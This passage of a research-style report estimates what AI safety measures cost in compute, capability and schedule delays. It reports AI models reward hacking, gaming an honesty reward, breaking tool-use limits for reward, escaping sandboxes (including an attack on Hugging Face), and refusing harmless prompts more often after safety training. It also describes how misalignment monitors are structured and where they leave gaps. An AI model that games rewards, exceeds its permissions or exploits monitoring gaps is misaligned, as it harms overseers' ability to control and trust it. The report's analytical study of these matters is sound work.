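where c₀ is the cost of the classifiers, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of applying the later stages to all the traffic, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of traffic that reach them.

The classifiers can need very little compute because they use numbers the model has already computed. A simple one might multiply each of 10,000 activations by a learned weight and add the results, which takes about 20,000 operations per token. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce that token. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes of this general type as an efficient way to detect reward hacking in real time, though Goodfire sells tools for studying models. Most of OpenAI's 20% presumably goes to the later stages, which have to read and reason about the attempts.

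In the October version of the system, frontier RL runs now skip the activation probes and go straight to a reviewer, a language model that looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For most other traffic, the probes still come first, and OpenAI sends the reviewer whatever they flag along with a random 5% of the rest. OpenAI describes this version in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) explains the stages.

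The reviewer could need much more compute on a frontier RL run, where it reads everything, than on ordinary traffic, where it reads only what the probes flag and 5% of the rest. If the probes flagged 10% of ordinary traffic, which is purely an assumption, the reviewer would read 14.5% of it (10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%). Reading everything is about seven times as much. The reviewer may also read the same text more than once, because it checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. If it reread the whole history at each of ten evenly spaced checks, it would process 5.5 times the length of the transcript, unless the software stored its earlier calculations.

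So the August estimate may be too low for frontier RL under the October design, or OpenAI may have reduced the reviewer's compute enough to compensate. No newer public figure seems to have replaced the 20%. By November OpenAI had also extended monitoring of its frontier models to most internal and external deployment settings, which would increase its total monitoring compute even if m had stayed the same.

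Developers can also improve monitoring by using more compute. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that a weak monitor oversees a strong agent better when it has more compute to think. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one run at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor, though the smaller model then needs more inference compute overall. An estimate of monitoring overhead would leave out this extra compute because the model being monitored uses it.

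### What the monitoring compute buys

Monitoring detects misconduct and helps with containment, but it does not itself train the model's values. When a misalignment monitor flags a training attempt, OpenAI deliberately leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in training, according to NDTV Profit, to avoid giving the model an incentive to hide misconduct. Training therefore still reinforces cheating that earns a high reward, even when the monitor has flagged it. The developer has to correct the model by other means, such as repairing the environment, changing the reward or stopping the run. OpenAI tracks these flags throughout training to help it decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run.

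Some evidence suggests that the detection works. In September, a model in a live training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and the system flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through the new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, points out that the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

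A low overhead can also mean that a monitor is missing things. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested the version of the system that OpenAI used until 21 July. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the internal coding traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, but closing gaps like these usually means processing more text, which takes more compute.

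### A worked example

The table combines the formulas for a hypothetical run. Only OpenAI's 20% figure comes from a developer. The rest, including the 70% share for inference, are assumptions.

| Measure | Assumptions | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Costs 20% of inference; inference is 70% of the run | 14% |
| Safety tasks | Equal to 5% of the run, added to existing tasks | 5% |
| Safety judges | A fifth of the model's size; short verdicts on every attempt | 3% |
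| **Total for these three** | | **22%** |
| KL reference model | Same size as the model in training | 10% |
| Environment review | One attempt's worth of compute per task; 32 attempts per task | 3% |
| Checkpoint tests | 20 checkpoints, 5,000 attempts each | 3% |
| **Total for all six** | | **38%** |

The 22% is slightly too low because the safety tasks also need monitoring and judging. Including that gives 1.05 × 1.17, an increase of about 23%. The inference share affects the total more. If inference were only half of the run, monitoring would add 10% and the 22% total would fall to 18%. If inference were 90% of the run, monitoring would add 18% and the total would be 26%. If monitoring a frontier RL run needed 40% as much compute as inference, instead of 20%, the total would rise from 22% to 36%, so a better estimate of this number would be especially useful.

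The example also suggests that the measures most directly concerned with values need less extra compute than monitoring. Safety tasks and judges together add 8%, while monitoring adds 14%. But compute alone is a poor basis for choosing between them, since a monitor may catch behaviour that the safety tasks failed to prevent.

### Why overhead matters more than it did in 2022

These percentages would have meant very little for InstructGPT. Its RL was meant to align the model with what users wanted, so almost all of it was safety and behaviour training in the sense used here. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the model. Contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to score the model's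 answers during RL.

OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-3 took very little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* puts the initial fine-tuning at about 0.1% of pretraining compute and the work with human comparisons at about 0.2%. The second figure is close to what the token counts give. RL used 256,000 episodes, which at 2,048 tokens each is about 520 million tokens, or 0.17% of the 300 billion in GPT-3's pretraining. This calculation covers only the weight updates on the model's own answers. It leaves out the compute for generating and scoring those answers, and for the extra updates on pretraining text that OpenAI used to protect the model's other skills. The true share was therefore higher, though probably no more than a few percent.

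OpenAI got a large improvement from that small amount of compute, so compute was hardly a reason to do less alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Capability RL has changed this, because the safety overhead now applies to a much larger stage. If RL takes a share R of all training compute and safety measures add 22% to RL compute, they add 0.22 × R to the total. With InstructGPT's R of 0.2%, that is about 0.04%. For Olmo 3 Think, post-training took nine of the 56 days, or 16%, so a 22% overhead on all of it would add about 3.5%. This somewhat overstates the overhead, since those nine days included fine-tuning and preference tuning as well as RL. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, safety measures would add 11%. Frontier developers rarely disclose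 R, so it is hard to say where they fall in this range.

### When compute is the constraint

Extra compute matters most when a developer's machines are already fully occupied. On a fixed cluster, a 22% overhead means that the same run takes 22% longer, or that the developer can do about 18% less capability RL in the same time. A developer that can rent more machines can spend more money instead. OpenAI appears to have faced this constraint in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

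The extra compute can slow the run if training has to wait for it. The software needs the judge's score and any KL penalty before it can update the weights, so a slow judge can hold up training. OpenAI's monitoring is asynchronous, so training continues while the monitors work, and the developer can put them on separate machines.

Staff time becomes the constraint when a person has to decide what an alert means. If monitors raise a false alarm on one attempt in a thousand, a run of 2.5 million attempts produces 2,500 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about five months of full-time work. OpenAI seems to have a similar problem. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent it from keeping urgent alerts active around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. Most others operate during business hours,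 and those for internal coding traffic are off.

Developers can replace some of this staff time with compute. OpenAI's investigating agents reconstruct what happened, run code to check it and compare the transcript with network logs before anyone receives an alert. IT Brief UK reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. A small team could handle that volume, which is about seven alerts a day. A more expensive investigating agent may be worth paying for even if it catches no additional misconduct, provided that it saves enough staff time.

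Extra compute helps less when the work has to happen in sequence. OpenAI had to move each research workload to more secure infrastructure before the workload could resume, and this depended more on engineers than on GPUs. Checkpoint tests can also delay a run if staff wait for the results before continuing it. A developer can spread thousands of tests across more machines, but if a single test takes an agent six hours, the full results will take at least that long.

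## Does safety training make models less capable?

Safety training can make models less capable, but the losses measured in published experiments range from about 31 percentage points of reasoning accuracy to almost nothing, and a few models improved slightly. Much of the difference seems to come from the training data and method. The experiments also use different definitions of safety, and nearly all test models much smaller than those frontier developers release.

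### Why one kind of training can undo another

A language model has no separate set of weights for safety. Teaching it to refuse a request changes weights that it also uses for algebra and code, so an update that improves one thing can damage another. Let s be the direction in which the weights should move to improve safety fastest, and c the corresponding direction for some capability. If training takes a small step of size η along s, the capability changes by approximately

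η · (s · c)

The dot product s · c multiplies the two directions weight by weight and adds the results. In a model with only two weights, for example, s might be (2, −1) and c might be (1, 3). Then s · c = 2 − 3 = −1, so each safety step reduces capability a little. A positive product would mean the step improves both.

The formula also applies in reverse, which is why capability RL can weaken earlier safety training. One way to limit the damage is to freeze some of the weights. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method, RPSA, that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest.

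### The geometry of the tax

Young develops a similar idea for a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Alignment training shifts the representations by an amount δ, and the KL penalty sets a budget B that limits the length of δ. Safety improves by the part of δ that lies along the safety direction, and each capability changes by the part that lies along that capability's direction.

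If α is the angle between safety and a single capability, the largest possible safety gain ΔS for a given capability change ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

The tax rate τ is then cos² α. With many capabilities, τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the span of the capability directions. A developer can still gain B√(1 − τ) in safety while holding capability fixed.

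Suppose cos α is −0.3, so the two directions conflict mildly and τ is 0.09. Moving straight along the safety direction gains B in safety and loses 0.3B in capability. Holding capability fixed still gains about 0.95B in safety, so the developer can avoid the whole capability loss by giving up about 5% of the safety gain. If the theory is right, a large capability loss may often mean that training lost more capability than it needed to.

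Because the tax rate is a square, it is the same whether safety and the capability pull in opposite directions or in the same one. Young describes the case α = 0 as an unavoidable trade-off, but there the equation gives ΔS = ΔC, so the two rise together. They conflict only when the angle is more than 90 degrees. A high τ therefore shows that safety and capability are entangled, but a developer would also need the sign before squaring to know whether improving one harms the other.

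Young also predicts how the rate changes with the width of the model, d, which is the number of values in each representation:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

Here τ₀ is the part set by the data, and m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident, because a narrow model has too little space for its many features. With 100 such capabilities, the accidental part falls from about 2.4% at a width of 4,096 to 0.6% at 16,384, but it stops shrinking if m′ grows as fast as the model does. The part set by the data doesn't shrink. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation however large the model is.

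The theory makes the strong assumptions that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions, that the change from training is small, and that the accidental overlaps look random. It describes average behaviour, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst possible prompt. It also takes the safety direction as given, though finding the right one may be the harder problem. Young reports no experiments and accepts that many other models would fit the earlier findings equally well. But a developer could test the width prediction by measuring τ for each task across a family of models and seeing which rates level off.

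### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

OpenAI ran into the tax early, with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that RL on human preferences made the model worse than GPT-3 at some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Their remedy was to keep some of the original training going. Alongside the RL updates, the model also trained on ordinary pretraining text, so the objective became roughly

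E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(pretraining text)]

where γ sets the weight of the added term. This removed most of the losses, and people liked the model's answers about as much as before. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it reduced the reward without fully restoring the lost skills. A likely reason is that the pretraining text protects only a particular body of knowledge and leaves the model freer to change elsewhere.

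Later researchers confirmed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reduce scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Lin and colleagues compared remedies in 2024 and found that averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a slight loss remains even with such remedies, and its definition of the safety tax treats some loss as inevitable.

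### Large losses after reasoning training

The losses can be much worse in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on worked solutions. That training had raised average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

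The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 safety examples, five times over. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. It reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell to 32.5%, lower than before the reasoning training. The other dataset, SafeChain, contains long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. It lowered accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

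The DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight GPUs, so a safety measure can need almost no compute and still make a model much less capable. Some of the scores are noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 13.3% means eight fewer correct answers. But the score on MATH500, which has 500 problems, also fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, a drop too large to be due to chance.

DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop reasoning after a few words, which would badly hurt its performance on hard mathematics problems. But length is probably not the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

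How familiar the training text is to the model may matter more. SafeChain reduced a DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, by one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because SafeChain's text resembled what the model would have written anyway. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the same test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% of cases to 30.5%.

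Safety training came last in every run, used only supervised fine-tuning, and included no reasoning problems to maintain the model's earlier skills. These results are therefore close to a worst case for a final alignment stage. DeepSeek-R1's last stage, by contrast, continued training on reasoning problems.

### Learning safety from the model's own answers

If unfamiliar text causes much of the damage, a developer could have the model write its own safety examples. ThinkSafe, an earlier method, does this by asking the model to refuse harmful prompts, filtering its responses and fine-tuning it on those that remain. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this still leaves a mismatch, because the model imitates a fixed set of answers instead of correcting the ones it would give now.

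OPSA is a form of on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher. The student answers a prompt without a special instruction. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that is given a safety instruction before the prompt, and training moves the student's prediction for each token towards the teacher's. For harmless prompts, the teacher is given an instruction to be helpful, which discourages needless refusals.

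Training changes almost nothing where the student and teacher already agree. On harmful prompts, they disagreed mostly in the first ten tokens of the response, where a model might write "Sure" or "Here". The disagreement had largely faded after about 30 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so it may change much more of the model's behaviour than a refusal requires.

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table averages their scores across the five models. The safety score, out of 100, accounts for both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts.

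| Method | Source of the safety answers | Safety score | Harmless prompts refused | Change in reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | None | 67.2 | 0.7% | None |
| SafeChain | A larger model | 74.5 | 1.6% | −4.5 points |
| ThinkSafe | The model itself, in advance | 85.7 | 9.9% | −3.5 points |
| OPSA | The model itself, during training | 89.7 | 7.0% | −0.4 points |

OPSA nearly removed the average loss in accuracy, but the models refused harmless prompts about ten times as often as before, a loss of usefulness that accuracy tests don't measure. OPSA protected very well against attacks that force the model to begin with a compliant phrase, but three of the five models were easier to break than their ThinkSafe versions when an attacker kept revising the prompt.

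The teacher's instruction made a large difference. The researchers tried 30 instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a test on three models, instructions that did this more often always produced a safer student. The method can therefore only bring out good behaviour that the model already shows when prompted well.

*EOPSA* (2026), which builds on this approach, found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the training signal. Much of the rest reflected differences in style that were unrelated to safety and distorted general capabilities. The paper proposes training only on the tokens that matter for safety.

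The results of Fu and colleagues also allow a rough check of Young's prediction about width. With ThinkSafe, larger Qwen3 models lost less, as expected, with drops of 7.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.6 at 1.7 billion and 0.7 at 8 billion. But with SafeChain, the larger of two DeepSeek models lost more than the smaller one, and the 32-billion-parameter models in *Safety Tax* lost even more in some runs. Size may help, but the choice of data and method can easily matter more.

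### When capability training leaves safety alone

In *Safety Tax*, reasoning training made models much more likely to answer harmful questions. That training was supervised fine-tuning, and RL may have a different effect. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on about 1,400 unsafe prompts before and after RL with verifiable rewards for mathematics or code. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by about three percentage points. In two models that had learned reasoning by supervised fine-tuning, one of them s1.1-32B, it rose by about 25 points.

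Their explanation is that RL makes successful approaches more common. In the theory, the ideal end point of training gives each approach a probability proportional to

p_ref · exp(g/β)

where p_ref is its probability before training, g is its chance of success and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If safe and unsafe approaches succeed equally often, training leaves their proportions unchanged. If unsafe ones succeed more often, training favours them.

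The KL penalty provides little of the protection here. The experiments used a β of 0.001 or less, and at 0.001 the formula boosts an approach that always succeeds e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as one that always fails. Real training stops long before that point, but the protection still has to come mainly from the lack of any link between success and harm.

Results for individual models also varied around the average. On the largest set of prompts, the harmful rate fell from 63% to 38% in a mathematics model that had started out very unsafe, but rose from 9.9% to 15.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model, which had started out much safer. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also not a fair test of the method, because those models learned from different data. So the results suggest that capability RL can leave refusals mostly intact, but not that it always will.

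### When the task rewards breaking the rules

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied the opposite case. The experiments used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that could complete its tasks within the rules but could earn more reward by breaking one. In one task, the model completes jobs using local computation and an outside service, which it is told to call only a limited number of times. Exceeding the limit gets more genuine work done, so it earns more reward even though the reward measures the work accurately.

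Shen trained one version of the model on task reward alone and another with a penalty of 1 for any attempt that broke a rule. The instructions stated the limits in both cases. In principle, the penalty works if it exceeds the most extra reward a violation can earn. The table shows the results from 48 attempts per condition.

| Result | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
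|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a rule, under the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Real work done, under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work done, with extra requests allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training with ordinary task reward made the model more productive, but also much more likely to go beyond what it was permitted to do. A developer who looked only at the amount and quality of the work would have considered the training run a success.

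The size of the capability tax depends on which test condition a developer uses. Under the limit, the penalty appears to reduce the work done by almost a quarter, from 0.908 to 0.689. But some of the work behind the higher figure came from requests the model wasn't allowed to make, which the penalty is meant to prevent. When extra requests are allowed, both versions can use the service freely, and the loss is about 3%.

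In a different set of tasks, where approval and evidence requirements changed during the work, the penalty did not seem to reduce how much of the work got done. The version trained with it finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the version trained on task reward alone, and both did all the required work. Neither had trained on tasks of this kind.

These findings are compatible with those of Cho and colleagues. Solving a mathematics problem gives a model no reason to become more willing to answer harmful questions, whereas Shen designed tasks that linked success to violation. The important question for a production run is how many environments contain such a link unintentionally. Anthropic's review flagged over 10% of its environments for various problems, which suggests that the number may not be small.

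### Training on both at once

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes safety and reasoning in the same RL updates. After a small round of supervised fine-tuning on safety, the method selects prompts of moderate difficulty for the model from two pools, one of harmful prompts and one of mathematics, coding and general problems. Another language model grades the safety attempts on four points, including whether the reasoning identifies the danger and whether the answer is consistent with that reasoning.

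The method also removes the part of each safety update that would directly damage reasoning. In the two-weight example, the safety direction (2, −1) had a dot product of −1 with the capability direction (1, 3). The method would change the safety direction to (2.1, −0.7), which has a dot product of zero with the capability direction and keeps 98% of the original safety gain. This resembles the route in Young's theory that improves safety with little loss of capability, but it works on the model's weights instead of its representations.

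Sun and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Average safety scores rose from 31 to 83 on the smallest model, from 44 to 93 on the middle one and from 66 to 94 on the largest. Average scores on general tests changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, respectively. RL with a single safety reward and no such protection lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average on general tests by between three and four points.

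The researchers' claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is too strong. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, though small gains elsewhere kept the average steady. The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than the claim. It rules out direct damage only for very small steps and protects only the skills that the reasoning pool exercises. Real steps have a finite size, and their side effects can add up over a long run.

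### What each experiment counts as safety

These numbers are hard to compare because each experiment measures something different.

| Experiment | What counts as safety | What counts as capability |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Few harmful answers to harmful questions | Mathematics and science tests |
| Fu and colleagues | Few harmful answers and few needless refusals | Mathematics, science and coding tests |
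| Cho and colleagues | Few harmful answers to unsafe instructions | Mathematics tests |
| Shen | Keeping to stated limits while using tools | Amount of real work done |
| Sun and colleagues | Safe answers and safe reasoning | Mathematics, coding and knowledge tests |

A model could do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. An agent that always refuses to help make a weapon might still exceed its spending limit, and a careful agent might be easy to trick into giving dangerous advice. Cho and colleagues did not test tool use, so their result doesn't show that RL with verifiable rewards preserves good conduct in agents.

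One safety metric can improve while a closely related one gets worse. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, RL with a single safety reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's rate of safe answers from 85% to 98%, but the share of cases in which its reasoning met the benchmark's safety standard fell from 38% to 12%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations and found that a model's rank on one evaluation only weakly predicted its rank on another. The results had some common pattern, but the average rank correlation between two evaluations was about 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

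The choice of test questions matters too. One of the harmful questions in *Safety Tax* asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Training a model to refuse this takes away harmless knowledge, which some users would already call a capability loss. A developer mainly worried about agents that cheat or break into other systems has little reason to train for such refusals, so the capability loss measured from refusal training may be a poor guide to the loss from its own safety training.

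### Can the tax be negative?

Safety training could make a model more capable if it removes behaviour that was getting in the way of good work, such as reward hacking. In another of Shen's tasks, the model repairs software and publishes reports on it, and the reward depends on the reports. With task reward alone, the reported score approached its maximum while the repairs got worse. A penalty for invalid reports removes this easier way to earn reward, so the model has to repair the software instead.

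Shen took models trained only on this repair task and tested them on a separate resource-allocation task. Under a resource limit, the version trained with the penalty made fewer profitable violations, 27.4% against 45.2%. When the rules allowed more resources, it also did more real work than the version trained on task reward alone, 0.646 against 0.572. The safety measure therefore improved capability in this test, although the result comes from one small model and 32 test tasks.

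OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits suggests the same thing. Jagadeesh and colleagues left all health and science conversations out of the trait data, and the model still improved on health evaluations, including some with criteria written by physicians. But those criteria cover safety as well as quality, so part of the gain may come from better conduct rather than better medical knowledge.

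Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, found that the three safest were all reasoning models. OpenAI's newer models also score better on beneficial traits than its older ones. These results make it unlikely that capability always comes at the expense of safety. However, developers may also have given the more capable models more or better safety training, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability.

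Whether a tax counts as negative often depends on the baseline. In Shen's first task, with extra requests allowed, the model trained with the penalty did more work than the untrained model (0.965 against 0.834), which looks like a negative tax of 13 points. Compared with the model trained on task reward alone, the tax was positive, at about three points. A developer deciding how to allocate its RL compute needs the second comparison, but many studies report only the first.

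Small gains can also be misleading. OPSA raised the largest Qwen3 model's average score by 2.5 points, but the whole gain came from two coding tests, and the model's scores on the three mathematics and science tests fell slightly. On one of those coding tests, SafeChain raised the same model's score by almost as much as OPSA did, even though it made the model less safe overall. ThinkSafe made the model much safer but slightly lowered its score on that test. OPSA's gain on the test may therefore have had little to do with safety.

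### Does the order of training matter?

Safety training probably makes models less capable, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. In *Safety Tax*, reasoning training damaged safety and later safety training damaged reasoning, which suggests that models do best at whatever they were trained on last. But OPSA also came after reasoning training, and it caused almost no average loss of capability. A final safety stage can therefore leave capability nearly intact, at least for small models and when safety means refusing harmful requests.

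The evidence that mixing helps is a little more direct. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning problems from their RL stage, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH-500 and 30.1 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, and safety did not improve. InstructGPT's pretraining mix had a similar benefit. In both cases, though, the alternative was to leave the old material out, and nobody tested the same material in a separate stage. Continued practice may protect a skill whether or not it is mixed with the safety tasks.

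Mixing in ordinary tasks is a poor substitute for a safety objective. Shen trained some models on task reward alone and varied the share of tasks in which breaking a rule increased the reward. After the same amount of training, a model with a 25% share broke a rule in a way that increased its reward in 18.8% of attempts at the service-request task, compared with 81.3% for a model with a 100% share. But with further training, the model with the 25% share reached 97.9%. The ordinary tasks had delayed the problem, and a developer who tested early might have thought they had prevented it.

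To settle the question of order, a developer would need several runs from the same starting model, with the same data and total compute. One run would put safety training first, another would put it last, and a third would mix it in throughout. A fourth, with only capability training, would be the baseline for measuring how much capability each arrangement lost. The developer would also need to test refusals and agentic conduct separately. None of the experiments here does all of this.

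The other large gap in the evidence is scale. Shen says the computing budget didn't allow matched runs across model sizes. OpenAI's experiment matched compute between its two main runs, but it compared trait data with no trait data, so it can't show whether the same data would have worked as well at the end of training. Sun and colleagues trained the largest model in any of these studies, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 processors for 500 steps. Their main comparison includes the starting model and four other released models, but no matched run without the safety training. The trained model scored 85.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and the only general capability score in that comparison, against 86.6 for the starting model. Frontier developers could get better evidence without repeating a whole run by branching several short runs from a single late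 checkpoint, though short runs might miss losses that build up slowly.

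## How much do safety measures slow development?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped parts of their frontier training for safety reasons, usually for a few days to several weeks. A developer that stopped all its capability work for a month would fall about a month behind, which is at most about 1.2 points on a capability index where the best score rises by about 15 points a year. The actual stops were partial, so they probably delayed development by less than their length suggests. Most of the lost time seems to have been spent on containing models and securing computer systems, and less on protecting the models' values.

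### How a safety measure becomes a delay

A safety measure delays a model only if something else has to wait for it. Suppose a run needs 1,000 environments and reviewers have cleared 950. If the developer can start with those and add the other 50 later, the review doesn't delay the run. But if those 50 are the only ones that teach an important skill, the run may have to wait.

Waiting times grow quickly when environments arrive faster than people can check them. Suppose a developer builds 500 environments a week, automatic checks flag 50 of them, and reviewers can resolve 40. The backlog grows by ten a week, so after 20 weeks it reaches 200 and a newly flagged environment waits five weeks. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026. It was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, a person had to rule on every flagged one, and faults were appearing faster than staff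 could filter or fix them.

Flags during a run can be more disruptive, because the whole run may have to stop. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts can force such a stop. If staff couldn't clear four alerts in time during a 60-day run, and each alert stopped the run for 12 hours, the run would take two days longer, or about 3%.

Changing a reward means repeating experiments. Suppose a team adds a reward for honesty, tries it in a three-day run, and finds that the model has started to add pointless disclaimers. The team revises the reward and tries again. Four rounds take 12 days, and more machines won't help much, because each revision depends on what went wrong in the round before. Shortening the trials is risky because a problem that is rare early in training can become common later. In one of Shen's experiments, a model at first broke a rule for extra reward in fewer than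 a fifth of its attempts, but did so in nearly all of them after further training.

The longest delays within a run are likely to come from going back to an earlier checkpoint. The time lost is roughly

delay = t_before + t_unnoticed + t_repair

where t_before is the time between the last clean checkpoint and the start of the bad behaviour, t_unnoticed is how long the behaviour then continues before staff find it, and t_repair is how long the run stands idle while they fix the cause. With daily checkpoints, t_before is at most a day. A habit that staff notice after two days might therefore cost four or five days in all, whereas the same habit could cost more than a month if they noticed it after 30 days.

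Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, and has since been building tools to monitor RL for undesirable behaviour. Such monitoring needs compute throughout the run, but it can save time overall if it catches a problem early enough.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of the RL run for Mythos Preview after the model picked up the two habits described earlier, writing notes to a reviewer who wasn't part of the task and adding disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again. The three days cover only the discarded training. Anthropic has not said how long the diagnosis and repairs took, so the calendar delay may have been longer.

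In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month, partly because of the growing backlog and partly because it had accidentally trained on chains of thought. While tracing the cause of the accidental training, the company found other problems in software that had become messy over time. During the freeze, the teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt that software, while environment owners tested and fixed the environments they had built. Anthropic also flagged over 10% of its production environments during the freeze, and these needed repair and a new certification before they could return.

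RL training can continue while changes to environments are frozen, but Anthropic does not say whether its runs did that month. If they did, the main setbacks were a month without new or improved environments and the time people spent on the repairs.

Some of that work would have been worth doing for capability alone. If a task is so broken that every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from it and the compute is wasted. If 3% of the compute in a 60-day run went to such tasks, removing them would save almost two days, both in that run and in each similar later run that would have included them. So the net delay from the freeze is probably less than a month, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

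Anthropic's security team began a separate effort in early April, before the July incidents. The effort took priority over other work across the company, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

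After the July incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused, either pending human review or until the classifier was improved.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It had already moved several dozen employees to safety projects, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and was now moving more than 100 others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident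 had prompted the decision. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Outsiders can't check these dates because Anthropic is the only source for both the original schedule and the new one, as Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. The commentary also cites an earlier statement in Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic said there in October that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft. The commentary accepts that some delay probably occurred, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But the S-1 passage it describes concerned security, and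 the November announcement gave alignment as a second reason, so it is hard to tell how much of the six weeks alignment work required.

### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from generating output in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. Some needed only the new controls, and others needed further changes.

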